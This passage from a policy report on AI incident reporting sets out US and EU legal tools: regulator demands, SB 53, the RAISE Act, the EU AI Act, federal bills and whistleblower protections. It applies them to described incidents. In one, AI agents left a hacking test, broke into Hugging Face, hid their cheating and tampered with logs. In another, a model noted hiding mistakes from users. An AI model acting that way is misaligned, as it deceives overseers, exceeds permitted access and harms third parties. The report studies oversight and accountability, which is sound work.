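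Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts some research and testing before release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen maintains the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her argument is stronger for models that the developer later releases.

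The requests had produced no public finding of a violation by 11 October and apparently no fine by early December. The companies' answers remain unpublished. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has meanwhile opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel, so it will not have to depend entirely on what developers choose to tell it. EU law also imposes a separate duty to report serious incidents.

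### Who gets to see the answers

The three authorities' tools differ most in their secrecy and penalties:

| | FTC civil investigative demand | FTC section 6(b) order | Grand jury subpoena | Commission request under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspected violation of a law the FTC enforces | A study, with no suspicion needed | Suspected federal crime | A check on compliance with the AI Act |
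| Speed | Sent 85 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack | Usually 45 days to answer, and about a year to a report in the 2024 study | No publicly known subpoena over the 2026 incidents | First sent 34 days after OpenAI's admission |
| Access to answers | FTC, other enforcement agencies, and congressional committees on request | FTC and congressional committees, with findings sometimes public | Prosecutors and grand jurors, with very limited exceptions | Commission, with protection for trade secrets |
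| Penalty for refusing | Contempt of court, after a judge's order | Daily penalties, and possibly a court order | Contempt of court, including possible jail | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has the clearest authority to ask about safety and can impose the largest direct fine. The FTC has to find a link to consumers, but it can investigate an unreleased model if the company's records contradict its public claims. Neither regulator is known to have uncovered a new incident. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the Hugging Face attack and the three break-ins before the FTC and the Commission's AI Office sent their requests.

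Secrecy rules can affect who sees the record of OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test continue. The FTC could demand the staff messages behind that decision, but could not simply publish them. A congressional committee could ask the FTC for a copy. If prosecutors obtained the same messages through a grand jury, the committee would probably have to get them from OpenAI instead. The European Commission could also request the messages, but members of the European Parliament have no automatic right to see OpenAI's response.

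Secrecy helps investigations. Companies have less reason to resist handing over trade secrets when an agency will protect them, and witnesses cannot tailor their stories to documents they have not seen. Publishing details of an attack could also help someone repeat it. But many cases end in a settlement, in which the company typically admits nothing and the agency publishes only a summary of its allegations. The public might learn that a developer had misled consumers without seeing the logs or finding out who ignored a warning.

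Legislators still turn to regulators when they cannot compel answers themselves. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that on 30 November Casar and 36 other House Democrats asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate Google over a plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for students. They also wrote to Google directly. If the agencies investigate, signing the letter will not entitle any of the 37 members to see what Google tells the agencies.

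## Laws and bills that require incident reports

A reporting duty applies even when no one outside the company suspects an incident, unlike a letter or an FTC demand. By late 2026 California and the European Union required frontier developers to report incidents, and New York's requirement was due to begin on 1 January 2027. Congress had several bills before it but had passed none.

How much developers must disclose under these laws depends mainly on how each law defines an incident. California's law would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed this. The law would almost certainly not have required a report on Anthropic's 20 visa applications.

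### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act adopted much of California's wording after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with the legislature. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines in days for these reports.

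| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 and the code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Largely the same developers | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Which incidents | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Closely follows California's four kinds | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
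| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
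| What becomes public | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual reports from the new office | No general duty to publish incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's fine applies only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a big enough model must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

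In Europe, a developer that has not signed the code, such as Meta, must still report incidents without "undue delay" under Article 55, but can argue about what that phrase means. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California allows but does not require developers to amend their first report.

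California's four kinds of critical safety incident are:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

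A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

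These conditions exclude some alarming events. For example, the first clause would not require a report if someone stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with the model.

### What California does with the reports

A report to the Office of Emergency Services must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports, which could help if someone outside a company found traces of an agent's activity.

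It is unclear whether any developer has filed a report. The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, so OpenAI could have filed one about the Hugging Face attack without the public knowing.

From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the governor and the legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and aggregated. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A reader might learn how many incidents developers reported and what kinds, but not which company was responsible. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so the Office may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

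California's legislators can learn more about incidents than the public can. The Office or the state's attorney general may send them individual reports after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The Office and the attorney general may also send reports to the federal government but are not required to.

Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A developer that took an escape seriously might mention it there even if it did not qualify as a critical safety incident. But the summaries concern risk rather than individual events, so a developer could describe its controls in general terms and leave the escape out.

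### The Hugging Face attack and the visa forms

The following table applies each condition to the two incidents. New York's duty had not begun when they happened, so its entries are hypothetical.

| Law | Condition | Hugging Face attack | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Access to or theft of weights, with death or injury | Not met: no reported injury | Not met |
| California and New York | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Probably not met: no reported deaths or billion-dollar damage | Not met |
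| California and New York | Loss of control, with death or injury | Not met: control lost, but no reported injury | Not met: control arguably lost, but no injury |
| California and New York | Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably met | Not met: no reported deception of Anthropic |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | Not met | Not met |
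| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not met | Not met |
| EU AI Act | Breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | Possible, if the agents exposed personal data | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable | Not met |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | Probably met | Probably not met: the model did not hack the site |

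Whether the incident must be reported in California depends on the law's deception clause. METR's president testified that the agents tried to hide their cheating and interfered with logs, which looks like deception meant to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. The clause exempts deception during tests designed to elicit it, but that exception probably does not apply here, because the test, ExploitGym, was designed to measure whether a model can exploit security flaws.

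The condition about catastrophic risk is more open to dispute. OpenAI could argue that the agents were acting to improve a test score and did limited damage. A regulator could reply that about 700 agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and that the law names such an attack as one route to catastrophe. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have ruled on the clause.

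If the same agents had broken into Hugging Face without hiding anything from OpenAI, the deception clause would have left the attack outside all four kinds of incident. The clause also covers only deception of the developer, so it would not clearly apply to one of the six cases that OpenAI published in September, in which a model wrote notes to itself about hiding mistakes from the user.

In Europe, the attack fits the code's category of cybersecurity breaches well. But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models, as the European Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Article 55 does not mention cyberattacks, so OpenAI could also argue that an attack without serious harm is not a "serious incident" under the act, even if the code covers it.

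The deadlines would have made little difference to how soon OpenAI admitted its role, because it told the public on 21 July, the day after it traced the attack to its own agents. If the deadlines ran from 20 July, a report would have been due on 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the European code and 4 August in California.

Starting the reporting deadline earlier would have made more difference. OpenAI knew by 6 July that its agents had exploited a flaw to take over its software repository, because it told the software's maker that day. If the takeover already counted as a critical safety incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 21 July, after the attack was over.

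No deadline in these laws would have helped with the visa forms. The first application was filed in May, and Anthropic told the State Department in October. The laws would therefore probably have required a report on an incident that became public within days, but not on the visa forms, which stayed hidden for months.

New York's legislators had originally passed a wider definition in June 2025. It included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if either event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, the Hugging Face attack could have qualified even if the agents had not deceived anyone. The visa forms would probably still not have met the increased-risk requirement.

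### The SEC's four-day rule

Companies must also report incidents under laws not written for AI. Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. They must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on their finances.

The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material. This may be well after the company discovers the incident, but the SEC requires it to decide without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone publication if publishing would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

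OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies during the summer incidents, so the four-day rule did not apply to them. Anthropic has to keep its October prospectus free of material errors and omissions while its share offering is pending. Once its registration takes effect, it will also have to follow the four-day rule for new incidents.

The change may be smaller than it sounds because the SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. If Anthropic's model broke into another organisation's servers and left Anthropic's own systems intact, that would probably not meet the definition. The Hugging Face attack might meet it in part if OpenAI were a public company, because the agents also damaged OpenAI's infrastructure.

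A second obstacle is that the incident must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Twenty incomplete visa applications are unlikely to affect the value of a company as large as Anthropic, but they could become material if they led to a costly lawsuit or new government restrictions. A listed company would then have to consider them when preparing its regular reports, though this might be months after the incident.

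### Data breaches and critical infrastructure

All 50 states require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require them to notify a regulator. Merken and Scarcella note that the rules differ between states and that no comprehensive federal equivalent exists, although healthcare and financial companies have their own federal duties.

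These laws generally place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. If an AI agent copies a hospital's patient records, the hospital has to notify the patients. The agent's developer may have no such duty, even if the developer's logs are the only clear evidence of what the agent took. In one incident described in Anthropic's prospectus, a model viewed a person's data on another organisation's system. That organisation could hardly decide whether it had to notify the person until Anthropic told it what had happened.

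State laws also cover only particular combinations of data, such as a name with a social security number or a username with a password. The credentials that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face might qualify in some states. Stolen source code would not, and submitting a false tip to a police website is not a breach of this kind.

CISA's pending 72-hour reporting rule for critical infrastructure has a similar limit, because it would also require the victim of an incident to report it. The version CISA proposed in 2024 would cover many larger organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology.

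A developer could be one of those organisations. If OpenAI were, it might have to report the damage its agents did to its own systems, and CISA could use the report to find the victims outside the company. But the proposed rule exempts activity carried out in good faith at the request of the system's owner, and a developer might argue that the exemption covers its own security test. The argument would be weak for agents that had left the test environment, but considering it could take up much of the 72 hours the company has to report.

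### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". This is probably Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill's text dates from 23 June, 18 days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9477, with the status "introduced".

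Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* presents the bill as an answer to the government's lack of a formal way to learn when something goes wrong. The Commerce Department would decide within 180 days which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of these has occurred:

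- A model shows that it is trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access.
- Someone steals model weights or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to copy them out by itself.
- A model has capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks or the development of weapons, or it shows unprompted that it can greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security.
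- A serious incident was reasonably likely, and only luck or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it.

Commerce could add further categories by regulation. The main difference from California's law is that the bill would cover incidents in which no one was harmed, such as a failed attempt to evade oversight.

The near-miss provision is narrower than the October federal guidance. It covers a disaster that a third party or luck prevented, but not one that the developer's own controls stopped. If a network block worked as intended, this provision would not require a report, though the developer might still have to report the model's attempt to get around the block.

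Like California's law, the bill has an exception for tests, but the exception applies only if the behaviour results solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. The Hugging Face attack would probably not qualify, since ExploitGym was supposed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment.

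OpenAI first saw forbidden internet access around 26 May, which under this bill could have led to a report by about 2 June. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 4 July, a week before the break-in. Both dates assume that what an internal team or on-call staff knew counts as the company's knowledge, which the bill does not specify.

The visa forms are a harder case. Anthropic's model used a public website, so it did not clearly gain unauthorised access or try to evade oversight. Commerce could argue that the model undermined its operators' ability to control it reliably, which the bill also covers. Anthropic could reply that the model opened the wrong website by mistake after a practice page failed, and did not attempt to do anything to its operators.

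The bill would also require Commerce to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees within 30 days of receiving a report, or within 48 hours if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Commerce would not have to inform ordinary members or the senior minority members of those committees, so Casar would still have had to write letters or ask a chair.

The public would see much less, because the bill exempts the reports from federal and state disclosure laws. It also restricts their use against the developer that files them. A company that failed to report could owe up to $2 million for each violation. Each further day would count as another violation, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $60 million.

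Commerce might also struggle to sort urgent reports from routine ones. By late 2026, the provisions on capabilities could cover almost any new flagship model. If developers reported every such model, officials might take longer to notice a report of an escaped agent.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, borrows California's definition but would count unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control even without injury. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify as loss of control. The bill does not define loss of control in its list of terms, so Commerce and the developers could disagree about the visa forms.

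A developer would have to report to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports sent to Commerce. A developer that failed to report could be penalized up to $1 million a day.

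The FRONTIER Act would give Congress an annual report from January 2028, but the information about incidents would be anonymised and aggregated. Congressional leaders would therefore get less information about incidents than under Moran's bill.

Under the bill, the under secretary could order a new assessment after an incident of any of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed outside organisation would carry out the assessment. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff on request, which METR had no right to at OpenAI. The organisation would have to describe any important limits on what it could see.

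### Other federal proposals

On 24 September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a disclosure bill that the FTC would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The bill would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse or dangerous operation, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*.

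A company would update these statements when it released a new model or substantially changed an existing one. The bill, called the AI Systems Transparency Act, does not seem to require reports of individual incidents, so a company could leave out an escape by an unreleased model. The statements could still give the FTC more specific safety claims to check.

PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill was part of a push for stronger federal oversight after the summer's incidents. It is unclear whether the bill would compel incident reports or affect state laws.

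Warner had already introduced a separate bill on 21 July, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines a safety incident unusually broadly, as any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. However, reporting would be voluntary. NIST would have a year to set up a way for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers to share confirmed or suspected incidents, and would link reports about the same event under a single identifier.

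| Bill | What triggers a report or disclosure | Recipient | Effect on state reporting laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near-misses | Commerce, which informs congressional leaders and six chairs | No clause that overrides them |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control, access to weights, catastrophic harm, deception of the developer | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Would override them in its July form |
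| AI Systems Transparency Act | Release of a new or substantially changed model | The public, with enforcement by the FTC | Unclear |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim bill | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Warner's July bill | Voluntary reports of confirmed or suspected incidents | NIST | Unclear |

Maria Cantwell, the likely next chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework rather than a bill on 7 October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would have to report incidents in which they lose control of an autonomous agent, a critical safeguard fails, or dangerous hacking abilities are involved. As described, none of these criteria requires an injury. Developers would also have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents.

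Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft bill that Anthropic wrote and shared with members of Congress. The bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would separately have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, so officials would not depend entirely on the developer. Under the June framework on which Anthropic based the draft, the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if it has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

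### Federal law and the states

A federal reporting law could replace the state laws or leave them in place. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California's legislators could then lose their own source of incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand.

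Senate negotiators were also considering an override of state AI laws in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft combined the override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Anthropic's proposal would also override some state laws on incident reporting.

Companies want a single standard because they operate in every state. Matt Schruers, head of an association of computer and communications companies, warned at a panel on 1 December that states could adopt different definitions and impose heavy costs on small businesses. He argued that the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

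That concern is reasonable for incident reports. After an escape, engineers would have to compare the event with several definitions while still trying to contain it. But the burden on small businesses matters less here because California's threshold already limits the duty to companies that train extremely large models. A single federal form, shared with interested states, would remove most of the duplication.

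Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of eliminating them. On 16 September, at least 18 organisations wrote to Senate leaders with a similar request for binding federal standards that states could exceed. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they also complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

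California's law already lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer can then meet its state reporting duty by following the designated federal standards. The state and federal governments could therefore share a single reporting process without Congress preempting the state law.

The White House has opposed some state AI legislation. In December 2025 the president directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, although a president cannot repeal them. In a February 2026 letter, the administration called a Utah bill "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without dissent, Broadband Breakfast reports, but died in the state Senate after the letter.

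### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September, four days after acknowledging its role in the wiki episode, OpenAI asked Congress to impose safety rules on it and its competitors. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, proposed clear incident-reporting rules, mandatory monitoring for misalignment, and prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). He also called for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment.

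The request for written notice could cover more incidents than California's law, since a model can circumvent a control without injuring or deceiving anyone. It would probably have covered the takeover of OpenAI's repository in early July. The wording leaves open who would receive the notice and how soon counts as "prompt", so its value would depend on how Congress wrote the rule.

Mandatory monitoring would help developers detect incidents faster, which a reporting deadline that starts at discovery cannot do. With such monitoring, Anthropic might have discovered the false police tip in Philadelphia sooner.

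OpenAI also supported four California bills on topics such as independent evaluation and auditor standards, and Newsom signed two of them the day before the company published its proposal. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states create a national baseline that Congress can later adopt. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but later pushed to toughen it.

She also cautions that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. A large developer can afford monitoring teams and outside assessments more easily than a new competitor, and it may prefer rules it helped to write. Those motives are a reason to read OpenAI's wording carefully, but they do not make incident reporting a bad idea. A strict version of OpenAI's own proposal would require it to disclose more than the rules it faced in July did.

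### Objections to a federal mandate

President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation on 14 September and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Both worried mainly that regulation would hold back American companies.

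A narrow reporting law would do little to slow development, because a company can file a report and continue its work. The objection that a law would slow development applies better to bills that also let the government stop a model. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the commerce secretary suspend development in an emergency, so a member of Congress who supports its reporting duty might still vote against the bill.

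Another objection is that the law would address a problem that has not yet caused great harm. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading developers had disclosed involved damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. But Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026) that Congress should act while incidents are still warnings. He wants mandatory reports to cover internal training and testing, and wants developers to preserve the underlying logs and records of agents' actions.

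Carson's position fits the events of 2026 better, since the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. But developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in internal tests to learn how to prevent it, and they might run fewer of these tests if they had to report every worrying result to the federal government. Moran's exception for behaviour that a test was designed to elicit is a sensible response, although developers would have an incentive to describe their tests broadly enough to use it.

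Vague definitions could also produce too many reports or too few. Cautious lawyers might send Commerce every attempt by a model to use a forbidden tool, while others might decide that none of these attempts was serious. Moran's bill requires Commerce to describe clearly what developers must report and to avoid unnecessary burdens, but it leaves the department to decide the difficult cases.

### Prospects in the new Congress

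Like the American AI Security Act, these bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models and sees some bipartisan interest. But it considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto by Trump.

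Democrats have not settled on an approach either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' authority. Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

Utah may be an early test of federal limits on state reporting laws. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the state's failed bill, won a state Senate seat in November and plans to reintroduce it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, Utah could not enforce the bill's requirement to report incidents.

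## Employees and outside researchers as sources

In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 4 August for all material on any earlier incident in which its agents had gained unauthorised access to a computer system. The request did not name any earlier incident, so OpenAI had to decide which events fit the description. It could have left out the thousands of messages its agents had posted on a German wiki, on the grounds that the public could edit it.

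A month later, after outside researchers had found the messages, Senator Blumenthal could be more specific. He asked how OpenAI had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 of them on public websites over several weeks.

A company has less room to interpret a letter or subpoena that names an incident. But legislators have to know about an incident to name it, and if the company stays silent, they can learn of it only from an employee, a victim or an outsider who has found traces of it.

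### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect workers who report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who sees agents escape from a test may have no violation to report. If she tells a senator anyway, her employer can often fire her. Most American employees work "at will", so their employers can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

Federal employees have broader protection than AI developers' employees. They can generally tell Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. A NIST scientist who found a dangerous flaw while testing a model would therefore be safer reporting it than the engineer who built the model.

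Trade secret law has the same gap. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person give a trade secret to a government official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

A committee can issue a "friendly subpoena", one the witness wants to receive, to free the witness from a confidentiality agreement. But the subpoena does not guarantee that the witness will keep their job, and the committee must first know whom to call.

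### California's whistleblower clauses

California's SB 53 has closed part of the gap since January 2026. It protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for a report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one, if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

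- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53.

The first ground can apply even if no law was broken, but a catastrophic risk must still meet SB 53's high threshold of casualties or damage. An employee who knew about Anthropic's visa applications could hardly have met that threshold. The second ground may be more useful in practice because it covers a developer that fails to report a critical safety incident.

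The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The clause does not mention journalists or state legislators, and it is unclear whether Congress counts as "a federal authority".

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the reporting employee monthly on the investigation and share reports at least quarterly with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives before the Hugging Face attack. If they had used such a channel, the directors should have heard the warning too, but the state would not have.

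The main weakness of these clauses is their definition of who is covered, which does not mention contractors and probably excludes many of the engineers who build the models. Someone who trains models and hears from a colleague that one has escaped may have no protection.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill would protect many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, including Hawley. It would cover current and former employees as well as independent contractors, and it would protect reports of:

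- violations of federal law in the development or use of AI
- security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The third category resembles the rule for federal employees and has no minimum number of victims. An engineer could have used it to report OpenAI's decision to continue its test after the 27 June alert, but she would have had to argue that the danger was substantial.

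LegisLetter's *S. 1792* summarizes a bill that would let workers take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could get their job back and double the pay they had lost. They would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if it took more than 180 days to decide. A company could not use an employment contract to waive these rights.

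Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act argue that severance and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from speaking to the government. In June 2025, 22 groups made the case for it to Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Grassley's office. A year later, the bill was still in Cassidy's committee.

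Like the other pending bills, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Bernie Sanders, who leads the committee's minority, is the natural candidate to chair the committee in the new Congress. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu would lead a companion bill in the House.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Congress became interested in these agreements because of a dispute at OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later testified at Hawley's hearing, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

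Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the terms from its exit paperwork and released former employees from their promises, except where those promises were mutual.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with their boards, regulators and independent experts. A year later, California required an anonymous channel for reporting within the company.

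The complaint that whistleblowers sent to the SEC that summer was more serious for legislators. It alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency. Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July before he wrote to the company himself. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports, and it published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024.

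Another disclosure that summer concerned a 2023 breach in which a hacker stole information from OpenAI's internal messaging system. The company told its staff but not the public, which learned the details more than a year after the breach. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, warned its board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He attributed the firing to politics and said the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI denied that it had fired him for raising concerns.

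### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, where he worked until July, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

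Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He said people developing AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives were more frightened in private than in public. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the risks, while Anthropic understood them but believed it had to reach the goal first. He considered Anthropic's safety work sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

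He does not appear to have disclosed any new incident. A translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* mentions only one incident, the Hugging Face attack, which was already public. The translation does not mention Anthropic's visa applications, and Anthropic had not yet found the false police tip.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported Coxon's account of what developers believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, but said current models posed a relatively low risk.

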